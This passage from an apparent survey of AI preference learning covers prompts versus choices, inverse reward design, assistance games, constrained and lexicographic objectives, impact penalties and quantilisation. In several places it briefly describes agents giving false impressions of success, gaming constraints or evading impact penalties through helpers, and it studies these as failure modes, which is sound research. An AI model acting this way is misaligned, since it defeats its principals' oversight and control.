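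*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and proposes that people construct their preferences from memories, the social setting and their sense of who they are. The paper argues that this is simpler than assuming that people maximise utility and then supplying a utility function for every context. For a designer, though, a preference that someone constructs the same way every time is as useful as one that already existed. It matters more whether the principal would give the same answer on another day, or after hearing the case against it.

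A question can create the preference it was meant to measure if the person's answer isn't already settled. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers often make people choose between options they can't rank, and so record complete preferences that those people don't have. An agent that decides which houses to show the couple, and in which order, may therefore influence what they end up wanting.

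### Prompts and choices compared

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by choosing. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. For each person, one agent received the 13 choices and another received the prompt. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

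The agents' picks could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write a good prompt. The analysis covers 267 people and excludes 23 who had pasted text into their prompts and six whose prompts contained no information about their preferences.

| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
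| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and prompts is statistically reliable but small, at about 0.4 of a question out of 13. It looks larger against the 65% that an agent can reach without knowing anything about the person, because the prompt adds six points to that baseline and the choices add nine. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same choices, predicted 75%, so the agent used them about as well as that model did.

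An agent with two of the harder choices did as well as one with the prompt, and so did an agent with two choices from the pairs that test for Allais-type preferences. An agent with two easy choices did worse, probably because nearly everyone answers those pairs the same way.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Prompts that Claude wrote performed about as well as the choices themselves, so text can convey the information in the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. But Claude was given the choices and had no preferences of its own to put into words, so this result doesn't show that more effort would have helped the participants. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both wrote the prompts and made the predictions, its prompts worked no better than people's own.

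Giving the agent a person's choices worked better than giving it a prompt for 46% of people, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest for people who often showed Allais-type patterns. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent given the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Someone who treats a certain prize differently from a nearly certain one has more to explain in a prompt than someone who just dislikes risk.

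Participants also chose which of their two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, which isn't significantly different from chance. Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor choices came mainly from misjudging the agents.

An agent that has both the prompt and the choices must decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A principal who switches models may therefore unknowingly change how often the agent follows their prompt over their choices.

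### What lotteries leave out

Ellis and Huang score both agents against the person's later choices, which treats revealed preference as the true preference. An agent that learned from Ana's mornings would do very well by this measure, because it would correctly predict that she stays in bed. The experiment therefore shows which evidence better predicts choices, but it can't show which better conveys a preference the person doesn't act on. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that the comparison becomes harder when people favour the present over the future or say what sounds respectable.

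Choices between lotteries are also unusually informative, because lotteries consist only of payments and probabilities, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Someone planning a wedding has no record of a dozen earlier weddings, and the sentence "my father uses a wheelchair" rules out venues that a long series of choices might never exclude. But people can also leave far more out of a prompt about a wedding than out of one about a lottery. We therefore can't infer from these results which kind of evidence would work better for a task like this.

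### Differences in people's ability to instruct agents

A poor prompt about lotteries may come from weak writing or from a preference that is hard to describe. Imas, Lee and Misra avoided this ambiguity in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving every participant the same goal. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an AI agent negotiating to buy a used car and another for an agent negotiating to sell one. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more when their agents won a larger share, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

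The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical representation of their prompts explained 63%. Participants' gender and personality helped predict how their agents would do, although the agents had no information about the participants. Better models made little difference.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". But their task also required bargaining skill, so a participant could make the goal clear and still recommend a bad opening offer. The experiment is good evidence that people with the same goal get different results from agents, but weaker evidence about how well they can say what they want.

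### Treating the stated objective as evidence

If people state their objectives imperfectly, an agent can treat the statement as evidence of what they want instead of taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* does this by assuming that designers are more likely to write a proxy reward function if the behaviour it produces in the environment they have in mind scores well under the reward function that captures what they want.

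Suppose the true function is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of grass a robot crosses. Let w be a candidate for the true weights. Let φ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy in the environment the designer had in mind. Then

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the agent assigned to w before it saw the proxy. The product w·φ is the score of the robot's behaviour under w. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. The number β describes how good the designer is at writing proxies, and a higher β makes the proxy stronger evidence.

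For example, suppose a robot can reach its target in 10 steps, six of them over grass, or in 14 steps along a dirt path. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The designer either doesn't mind grass or wants an extra penalty of 2 for each square of it, and the robot initially assigns these two possibilities equal probability. The designer can write a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the path, or one that doesn't, which sends it straight across the grass.

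| Route | True score if the designer doesn't mind grass | True score if the designer minds grass |
|---|---|---|
| Across the grass | −10 | −22 |
| Along the path | −14 | −14 |

With β at 0.5, a designer penalises grass 98% of the time if they mind it and 12% of the time if they don't. When the robot finds a penalty for grass in its proxy, its confidence that the designer minds grass rises from 50% to 89%.

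Suppose the robot encounters lava, which the designer never thought of. The proxy gives lava no penalty, so a robot that took the proxy literally would drive across. But because the designer's map had no lava on it, a designer who would hate to lose the robot in lava had the same reason to write this proxy as one who wouldn't care. The proxy is therefore no evidence either way, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior.

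The robot's next move depends on how it handles uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves three steps, each worth one point, and harmful lava carries a 100-point penalty. A robot that maximises expected score takes the shortcut whenever it considers the chance of harm to be below 3%. *Inverse Reward Design* has the robot plan for the worst case among reward weights sampled from its beliefs, so it goes around the lava. The drawback is that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold that nobody had told it about.

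The worst case also depends on a reference point, since scores have no natural zero. The robot's typical behaviour in the training environment worked best of the reference points that *Inverse Reward Design* compares.

In tests on small grid maps, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method helped even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor values for each square. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The proxy was then no longer a weighted sum of the sensor values, so the method had to find a weighted sum that would produce similar behaviour and also estimate how uncertain the weights were.

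A designer can also give several pieces of evidence about the intended reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the method combines them as observations of that one reward. This was easier for designers than finding a single function that worked in every environment, and it led to better performance.

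### Assistance games

An agent that is unsure of the objective can also ask a person. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows. The agent's score depends on the true objective, not on the person's approval, so it gains by finding out what the person wants. It gains nothing by giving a false impression of success, as Wentworth's fusion-designing system could.

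In the Portland example, suppose the agent is 70% sure that the principal means Oregon. The right booking is worth $100 and the wrong one costs $200. Booking Oregon straight away is worth $10 on average, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. Asking first leads to the right booking, so it is worth $100 minus the cost of bothering the principal. The agent should therefore ask unless bothering the principal costs more than $90.

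If the agent is 99% sure, the question is worth only $3. It is worth even less if the principal can easily correct a mistake. If the agent is 70% sure and a wrong booking costs $5 to fix, booking immediately is worth $98.50 and the question is worth $1.50.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into agents based on language models. In its method, REVOIR, a model proposes several readings of a request, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. The agent asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking. This differs from choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most. The answer to "Is this trip for work?" may reveal a lot about the user, but it doesn't help if the agent would book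 the same hotel either way.

Researchers tested REVOIR on a household benchmark in which simulated users have hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, the agent satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

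Ordinary reasoning models did not learn this trade-off by thinking longer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, the models generally asked fewer questions, and their answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. All the users in these tests were language models, so real people may find the questions more annoying or answer them less clearly.

In an assistance game, the agent can learn what a person wants from their actions, without asking in words. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an agent helped players build houses in *Minecraft* without seeing the plans, which it inferred from what the players did. Each plan could be any of more than 10^400 arrangements of blocks. When the agent built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

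A simulated player working alone took 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house on average. With the agent's help, the player took 158 actions and the pair finished 80%. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the agent's help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is an advance on earlier assistance games, most of which had about ten possible goals or fewer. But every goal was a house made of blocks, and the agent could see everything the player did.

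### Separating preferences from mistakes

These methods all assume something about how people's wants lead to their actions. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the designer usually picks a good proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues need a model of how players build. Armstrong and Mindermann examined what an agent could infer without such an assumption.

They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including all of the person's biases. The agent knows the person's behaviour perfectly and tries to work out both. Ana's two habits show the difficulty:

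| | What Ana does | If she wants to get up at six | If she wants to sleep until eight | If she always does what she wants least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Sets the alarm for six | Right choice | Mistake | Mistake |
| Morning | Turns it off and sleeps | Mistake | Right choice | Mistake |

Each of the last three columns fits both rows. Another month of alarms would add only more of the same data, so it wouldn't help tell the columns apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if there are no restrictions on the planner. For example, Ana might care only about tulips and have a planner that ignores her wishes.

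Scientists normally deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this preference points to the wrong answers here. Any explanation that fits must produce Ana's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Several absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum:

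- Ana wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- At every moment, Ana wants exactly what she is doing.
- At every moment, Ana wants the opposite of what she is doing and picks the worst option.

A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how serious they are, and her behaviour alone doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann leave this as a conjecture, supported by examples. They point out, for instance, that irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include such details.

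Another explanation of almost the same length reverses both Ana's wants in the sensible explanation and the way the planner acts on them. An agent that accepted this reversed explanation would work against everything Ana wants. If the agent instead believed that she wants exactly what she does, it would set her alarm every evening and switch it off for her every morning.

Economists face a related problem. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique combination of preferences, beliefs and discounting. Someone who buys lottery tickets may love the thrill or overestimate the odds. Researchers can make progress by assuming one component to infer another. If we assume a serving player wants to win the game, for example, we can infer something about their beliefs from their serves.

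### Replies to the impossibility result

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with their result because people share normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what counts as a sensible want or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. Most people would say that what Ana decides when wide awake counts for more than what she does half asleep. An agent with that assumption can conclude that she wants to get up at six. An agent can therefore infer preferences, but only if somebody has given it such assumptions.

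The agent could also ask Ana what she wants, but talking is behaviour too, so an Ana who always does what she wants least would also say the opposite of what she wants. Her answer helps only if the agent assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is mild and seems better than starting with no assumptions, though it is less safe when people have something to hide or a reason to impress.

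Machine learning researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. This fails when errors are systematic, because a mistake that someone makes every day looks like a strong preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) replaces the fixed error rate with one that can change when there are signs of bias. This improved what a reward model learned from human feedback, even when bias detection was imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism, because the method may let a language model overrule what people explicitly said.

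Another option is to test people instead of only watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer can tell a biased person from an unbiased one. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80% of the thrillers she watches but notices her enjoyment only half the time. She chooses films exactly like a viewer who enjoys 40% of thrillers and always notices when she does. An assistant that sees only her choices has to guess which kind of viewer she is.

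Biechy and colleagues prove that deliberately disappointing someone several times in a row can expose confirmation bias, in which a person explains away bad results because they expected good ones. After enough bad thrillers, an accurate viewer gives up on the genre, while the biased viewer keeps watching. The test doesn't expose the viewer who overlooks half of her enjoyment, because she and the accurate viewer experience bad films in the same way. Even when the test works, a principal might object to an assistant that tests them by showing them bad films.

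People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can learn which option the person likes best, but not how much they like the others. If thrillers became unavailable, the observer wouldn't know what to offer instead. The observer can learn more by assuming that how often the person chooses each option depends in a known way on how much they like it, because the proportions then indicate the strength of their preferences.

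### The prior over objectives

An agent that infers an objective needs a prior over objectives, which someone has to specify. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), like other work on assistance games, assumes that both players know the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes little about the form of the true reward, but the agent still needs a prior over it. In *AssistanceZero*, the prior is a collection of houses, so an agent trained on it would be unlikely to guess that a player was building a bridge.

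If the prior gives the intended objective zero probability, no amount of evidence can change that. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. The robot's candidate functions are weighted sums of those three numbers, and probably none of them scores every kind of terrain correctly.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that a trustworthy prior over everything a user might mean may not be available, and they use a language model to propose likely interpretations. This covers common wishes without anyone having to list them, but it also makes the agent depend on the language model's estimate of what people usually want, which may be a poor fit for an unusual principal.

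*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes an assistant that learns over repeated rounds and observes the reward after each action. This assumption is optimistic for most real tasks. A booking agent, for example, sees whether the principal complains, but not how good the trip was.

A prior is still easier to specify than an exact utility function, because evidence can correct it. If the robot in the grass example had started with only a 10% belief that the designer minds grass, one proxy that penalises grass would raise this to 48%, and an independent proxy for a second, similar map would raise it to 88%. But if neither map contains lava, the proxies don't change the robot's belief about lava, so the prior matters most for things that nobody thought to mention.

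## Constraints, penalties and priorities

A principal who doubts the agent's beliefs about what they want can also set limits that the agent must respect while it pursues the objective. In a constrained decision problem, the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise: expected total reward

subject to: expected total cost i ≤ limit i, for every cost i

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

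Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 but breaks something on 4% of trips, and the slow one earns 8 and never breaks anything. The principal allows breakages on at most 1% of trips. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it earns 8 + 2p on average and breaks something on 4% × p of trips. The best policy within the limit is therefore to take the fast route a quarter of the time, which earns 8.5 on average and breaks something on 1% of trips.

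The principal could instead subtract a penalty for each breakage. With a penalty of k, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.04k, which equals the slow route's 8 when k is 50.

| Rule | What the robot does | Average reward before penalties | Trips with a breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1% | Fast a quarter of the time | 8.5 | 1% |
| Penalty of 40 | Always fast | 10 | 4% |
| Penalty of 60 | Always slow | 8 | 0% |

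With a penalty of exactly 50, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including always taking the fast one. So even the right penalty gives the robot no reason to limit the fast route to a quarter of the time. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, but a player can avoid being exploited only by doing the same.

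*ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on training agents under constraints, uses the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the idea that the right weights can replace the limits. It notes an exception for extreme limits. If the principal allowed no breakages at all, any penalty above 50 would work.

The best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise, which Szepesvári says is hard to justify to customers who want decisions they can reproduce and explain. A robot that makes only one trip and is not allowed to randomise has to take the slow route.

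The best policy can also depend on situations the robot isn't in. If half of all trips start from a second depot that has only a safe route, the robot can take the fast route half the time from the first depot and still break something on only 1% of trips. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained problems violate the independence and continuity axioms. Hamidi and Deacon's animal, which kept its risk of death below 10%, violated independence for the same reason.

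### Choosing a penalty or a limit

A penalty can fail even when the best policy doesn't randomise. Suppose the robot must commit to a single route, and a middle route earns 8.4 and breaks something on 1% of trips. The middle route is the best one within the limit, but no penalty would make the robot choose it, because the penalty would have to be below 40 for the middle route to beat the slow one and above 53 for it to beat the fast one. If the middle route earned 8.6, any penalty between 47 and 60 would work.

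*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a mathematical example of the same failure and argues that designers can seldom rule it out when they train neural networks. Penalties are safe in convex problems, where, roughly speaking, a compromise between two solutions is never worse than the average of the two, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

Penalties are also hard to tune, because a penalty sets how much of one quantity to trade for another, not the level the principal wants. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment that aimed to set half of a network's parameters to zero. Finding a penalty that did this took seven full training runs, while a method that uses the limit directly can need only one.

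Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot breaks something on more than 1% of trips, and raising the limit to 2% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 60 to 40 has a larger effect in this example but looks like a technical adjustment. They accept penalties for quantities the principal is willing to trade off. They also warn that a model may satisfy a limit on its training data and break it on new data.

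A common way to enforce a limit is to raise the penalty during training while the agent is over the limit and lower it while the agent is under. The delivery robot is three percentage points over on the fast route and one point under on the slow route, so the penalty rises three times as fast as it falls. The penalty hovers around 50, and the robot spends a quarter of its training on the fast route. At any given moment, however, the robot is taking one route or the other, so the final policy may depend on when training stops. *ReLOAD* presents a method that makes the final policy settle on the solution.

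Developers can train language models in the same way. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that uses two models trained on human feedback, one to score how helpful an answer is and the other to score how harmful it is. The language model learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, and the penalty for harm adjusts during training.

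### Limits on averages and limits on every run

A limit on average damage allows individual runs to far exceed it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeat an action that earns a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or it can stop. If no run may exceed 5 units of damage, the agent acts five times and stops. If the limit of 5 applies only to the average, an agent with no memory can continue with probability 5/6 at each step. Both agents earn 5 on average, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in a third of its runs and at least 20 units in about 3% of them.

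*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the stricter requirement as keeping the total cost within the limit with probability 1. To meet it, an agent generally has to remember how much of the limit it has used. The requirement may also be impossible to meet. If even the slow route had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something, neither route would satisfy a rule that the robot must never break anything.

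A compromise is to limit the average cost of the worst runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures this average over the worst tenth. If 90 runs out of 100 cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each, the average over all runs is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25, but the average over the worst tenth is 100, four times the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets without touching hazards, with a limit of 25 on the total cost of a run. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these robots also exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught them. It would have missed the problem with a robot in another task, whose cost averaged 20 over all runs, within the limit, but 204 over the worst tenth.

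Stricter constraints didn't help in these navigation tasks, because the robots stopped achieving anything useful before their worst runs came within the limit. But in simulated running tasks with a speed limit, one method kept the worst tenth of runs within the limit every time it was trained on three of the four tasks, and simpler methods succeeded on some of them.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that bad runs are controllable when an agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. This fits their results, but the successes were all in running tasks and the failures all in navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task might explain the results.

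*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of a new language model's harm scores with that of a reference model. It aims to make the new model no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. The paper reports fewer safety violations than with a limit on average harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. However, if the reference model occasionally does something terrible, this standard allows the new model to do so just as often.

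### Strict priority

A principal may want safety to come first, so that no amount of reward can make up for extra risk. This violates continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be outweighed. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to a list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent compares two options by the first utility and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

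Shakerinava and colleagues show when two utilities are enough. They assume a single disastrous outcome and an axiom they call Safety First, which ranks any gamble with a chance of disaster below every safe alternative. If preferences among safe outcomes also satisfy all four axioms, the first utility is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected reward, with disastrous runs counting as zero. If a breakage counts as a disaster, the fast route scores (−0.04, 9.6) and the slow route (0, 8), so the robot takes the slow one.

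For tasks with several steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add the assumption that past events don't change preferences about the future. The reward for each step is then multiplied by the probability that all later steps are safe. For example, a step that earns 10 before a 4% risk of disaster adds only 9.6 to the second utility.

They also prove that a lexicographic problem, unlike a constrained one, always has a best policy that doesn't randomise and is best from every starting point. Their proof assumes that both utilities are discounted over time, but the first utility above gives a late disaster the same weight as an early one.

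The drawback of strict priority is that any reduction in risk, however small, outweighs any amount of progress on the task. If the slow route has a one-in-a-billion chance of a breakage and staying in the depot has none, the robot never makes a delivery. Even if staying put is risky, the robot considers its deliveries only when two options have exactly the same probability of a breakage. Estimated probabilities almost never match exactly, so in practice the robot minimises risk and ignores its task. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and such goals may be uncommon.

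One remedy from earlier work is to allow some slack in the first priority. The robot could treat every policy within one percentage point of the lowest achievable risk as equally safe, then choose the one that earns the most. This is again a constraint, but some policy always satisfies it. If the robot instead applies the slack when comparing options in pairs, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three routes have risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6%, and the riskier ones earn more. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because their risks differ by more than a point.

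### Limits on what the agent itself does

An agent that puts preventing harm first may interfere with other people. If its first priority is that nobody breaks a vase, it has a reason to lock everyone out of the room. Shakerinava and colleagues compare lexicographic objectives to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or, "through inaction", to let them come to harm. A robot that took this literally would have to prevent every risk it could, including risks people choose to take.

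Many moral rules are narrower. A rule against killing forbids a person to kill, but it doesn't require them to minimise the number of killings in the world. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules side constraints in 1974. Suppose the delivery robot could break one vase to stop another robot from breaking five. It should do so if the aim is to minimise the number of broken vases, but a side constraint against breaking vases forbids this.

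A utility function that scores only the final state of the vases can't express that rule. Adding a record of who broke each vase only partly solves the problem. A robot that minimises the number of vases it breaks over its lifetime would still break one today to avoid breaking five tomorrow, whereas a side constraint would forbid breaking the one today regardless.

Side constraints are hard to apply under uncertainty. If the robot is forbidden to take any action that could break something, it can hardly move. If it may take actions with up to a 1% chance of a breakage, then 100 independent actions, each with a 1% chance, have a 63% chance of breaking at least one thing. The principal must also decide what counts as the robot's own action, since the robot could ask another machine to break a vase.

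Constraints that list what to protect are incomplete in the same way as objectives. Bond and colleagues found that people fail to list about half of the objectives they later recognise, so there is little reason to expect them to list everything an agent must not damage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content example, requiring diversity to stay at 5 or above would raise the final true utility from 14.1 to about 17.2, but well-being would still fall to 0.

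A constraint must also refer to the right quantity. If the limit applies to breakages that the robot detects with a microphone, the robot can satisfy it by driving along noisy streets, where breakages are harder to hear. An agent that maximises reward will also often go right up to the limit, so errors in its model can push it over. If the fast route really causes breakages on 8% of trips, the policy that seemed to meet the 1% limit exactly will cause breakages at twice the limit.

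### Impact penalties

Several methods are meant to protect things without the designer having to name them. An impact penalty discourages the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The designer has to choose a baseline state to compare the world with and a measure of how far the world has moved from it.

One baseline is the starting state, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. A robot that has to keep everything as it was might stop someone from eating their lunch. Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but this can lead the robot to undo its own good work. A robot that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had not acted.

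A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But the robot also has less reason to repair its mistakes. If it has opened a door and the wind is about to knock over a vase, leaving the door open counts as no impact. The penalty for opening the door must therefore account for the damage the wind could do later, which requires a model that can predict such delayed effects.

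Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures the states that the agent can no longer get to:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is the highest probability with which the agent could get from x to s. Suppose a room has four possible states, because its vase is either whole or broken and its door is either open or closed. The agent can reach all four states while the vase is whole but only two once it is broken, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5. There is no penalty for closing the door, because the agent can open it again.

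This measure depends on how the model divides up the world. Suppose the model has 1,000 positions for a chair and two states for a cat, alive or dead. Killing the cat rules out half of the 2,000 combinations, so the penalty is 0.5. Gluing the chair to the floor rules out all but two, so the penalty is 0.999. If the model doesn't represent the cat, there is no penalty for killing it. The designer can give some states more weight, but then has to specify which ones matter.

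Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty = average over auxiliary goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|

Here, Q_i is how well the agent could achieve goal i afterwards. The auxiliary goals can be random, so the designer doesn't have to know what people value. If the goals are "the vase is on the shelf" and "the door is closed", breaking the vase lowers the first value from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so the penalty is 0.5. Gains in ability are penalised too, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. If a master key would raise the robot's chance of achieving each goal from 0.6 to 0.9, the penalty for taking it is 0.3. The measure therefore also discourages an agent from gathering power it doesn't need.

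In 2020, Turner and colleagues reported that penalizing changes in an agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a game in which careless moves destroy growing patterns. The agents still completed their tasks. However, the penalty measures only what the agent itself could do, so an agent might evade the penalty by building a powerful helper and then restricting itself so that its own abilities seem unchanged. Extending the penalty to cover helpers would require deciding which other machines count as part of the agent.

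Both penalties also need a weight. If it is too low, the agent accepts serious side effects, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Some tasks, such as eliminating a disease, are supposed to have a large impact, and the measure doesn't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones.

### Quantilisation

Another way to avoid naming everything is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already consider acceptable. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced Jessica Taylor's quantilizers with the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those of human traders, ranks the actions by proxy score, and picks from the top fraction q in proportion to how common each action is.

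No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which also limits the expected cost. If c(a) is the cost of action a and is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If ordinary trading causes a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 trades. The same hundredfold limit applies to any other harm, including harms nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected the heap.

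Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes how the bound turns into a guarantee on true performance. If ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of at most k, the quantilizer's true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 5:

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true score |
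|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 32% | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 500 | −400.5 |

Taylor proved that choosing among roughly the top third of actions, ranked by proxy score, gives the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than their score but not much better. This guarantee bounds the loss, whereas the result on limited optimisation pressure in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows only that some amount of pressure helps on average.

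The guarantee fails if ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of them do 1,000 units of unnoticed good and half do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm. The hidden effects average zero, but the actions with the highest proxy scores may all be harmful. Carey shows that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the same results, treats unlimited hidden effects as the realistic assumption for fully general tasks, since ordinary actions can have far-reaching consequences. It leaves open whether quantilisation could work for narrower but still important tasks.

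Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Choosing from the top eighth of options twice can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, and after ten choices the factor exceeds a billion. In theory, a trading agent that buys or sells one share a minute could spell out a harmful computer program in its trades, even though each trade looks ordinary. Quantilising whole plans keeps the factor at eight, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for repeated decisions if the costs at different steps are independent. The trading example violates that assumption because the harm comes from the whole sequence.

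Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the true score. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise it fell over. Quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximising agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of human demonstrations also did much better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those, a pinball game, was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

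*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is accurate. More recent evidence comes from a related method, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best. This makes any given answer at most N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so N plays much the same role as 1/q.

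*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines when choosing the highest-scoring of N answers gives worse results as N grows. This depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If its errors follow a bell curve of constant width, more answers always help. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores reflect only errors as N grows, and the chosen answer becomes no better than a random one.

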